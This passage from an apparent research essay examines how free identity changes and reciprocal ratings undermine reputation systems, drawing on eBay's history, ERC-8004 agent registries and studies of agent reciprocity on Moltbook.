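The prisoner's dilemma from the introduction shows the problem. Suppose everybody trusts newcomers and a player loses f points for taking a new name. A player who defects and takes a new name every round earns 3 − f per round, compared with 2 for cooperating, so defecting earns more unless the loss is at least 1 point. Recording every defection doesn't help, because each one is recorded under a name that nobody uses any more.

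If players can take new names for free, newcomers have to earn trust. Suppose a newcomer must cooperate for one round while its established partner defects. A player who defects and returns under a new name gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, so defecting brings no expected gain if the continuation probability is at least 1/2. But every honest newcomer also loses those 2 points. Friedman and Resnick called this "paying dues" and showed that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are free. They suggested charging for names, or having a trusted intermediary issue each person only one name for a given setting without revealing who holds it.

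Registry data show that agent names are plentiful. On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each, while on BNB Smart Chain almost 265,000 addresses had registered about 1.2 each. Limiting registrations per address would stop the bulk registration on Avalanche but not the single registrations on BNB Smart Chain. These figures don't show that anybody dropped a name to escape a bad record, and *Web3 x AI Agents* suggests that many of the single registrations may come from people hoping for free tokens. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes keeping penalties attached to an agent's main identity even if the agent disconnects the account where it misbehaved, but an owner could still start again with a completely new identity.

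Reciprocity can also distort ratings. On eBay, buyers and sellers originally rated each other, and each could see the other's rating before responding. A buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return, so some unhappy buyers stayed silent or gave positive ratings. Direct reciprocity between traders thus made the ratings less reliable for strangers, who needed them for indirect reciprocity.

In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) studied this pattern in data from eBay and other platforms, then tested two remedies in the laboratory. One hid both ratings until both sides had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. The other added ratings that only buyers could give and that sellers could not trace to a particular buyer. These changes made ratings more accurate and increased trust and the efficiency of trade. eBay chose the second approach in 2007, and in 2008 it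 also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

ERC-8004 resembles the old eBay in this respect. As *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out, each rating permanently publishes the client's address, the agent's number and the score. An agent that receives a bad rating can therefore refuse to deal with that address again and, if the client is itself a registered agent, rate it badly in return. Hiding the reviewer's address would prevent this but make fake reviewers harder to detect, since Xiong and colleagues found them by tracing their addresses.

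Nobody seems to have shown that agents retaliate in this way. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) reports that clients had withdrawn none of 980 ratings, so there is no sign that agents pressured them to take back criticism. But so few ratings were linked to real deals that agents may have had little to retaliate against.

### Do deployed agents reciprocate?

Registry data could show whether agents reward good partners and avoid bad ones if agents rated each other, but they rarely do. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David analysed the Ethereum registries up to 9 June 2026 and found that most feedback came from ordinary accounts, not from registered agents. It is unclear how much of this feedback came from people, because a person may control an ordinary account directly or let software do it. About 95% of agents had no recorded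 client, and only about 0.5% had more than one.

More active agents tended to have better reputations, which OB-David attributes mainly to their having more opportunities to receive feedback. One reader objected that agents may do much of their business off the blockchain, and OB-David agreed that this could matter a lot, largely because Ethereum transactions are expensive. The public network of ratings is sparse, but this doesn't establish that agents seldom cooperate.

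Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for agents that opened in late January 2026, has much more activity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it had over two million registered agents. Researchers who study its network usually measure reciprocity as the share of connections that run both ways, such as when two agents have replied to each other.

By this measure, agents on Moltbook reciprocate little. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found less mutual interaction than in human networks, although the agents formed tight clusters. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they responded strongly to social rewards and enforced community norms but rarely engaged in real dialogue. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that behaviour on the site is either a thin imitation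 of human online behaviour or a kind of social behaviour very unlike ours.

These studies measure something different from reciprocity in a donor game, because a reply requires little sacrifice. Limited attention also restricts how many connections can be mutual. If 100 agents comment on a popular agent's post and it answers five of them, only 5% of those connections are mutual, however willing it was to respond.

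Human direction makes the results even harder to interpret. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* stresses that no human users take part in the interactions, while *Structural Divergence* cautions that people design the agents and set their prompts and goals. Both can be true, because an owner can decide how an agent behaves without writing its posts. An agent set up to advertise a product may ignore replies for that reason alone.

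Public data also don't show what was in an agent's prompt when it acted. An agent that never answered a comment may have ignored it, or its software may never have shown it the comment. A registry shows that a rating existed before a deal, but not that the buyer read it. Researchers would need the agents' logs to tell these cases apart, and those logs usually belong to the agents' owners.
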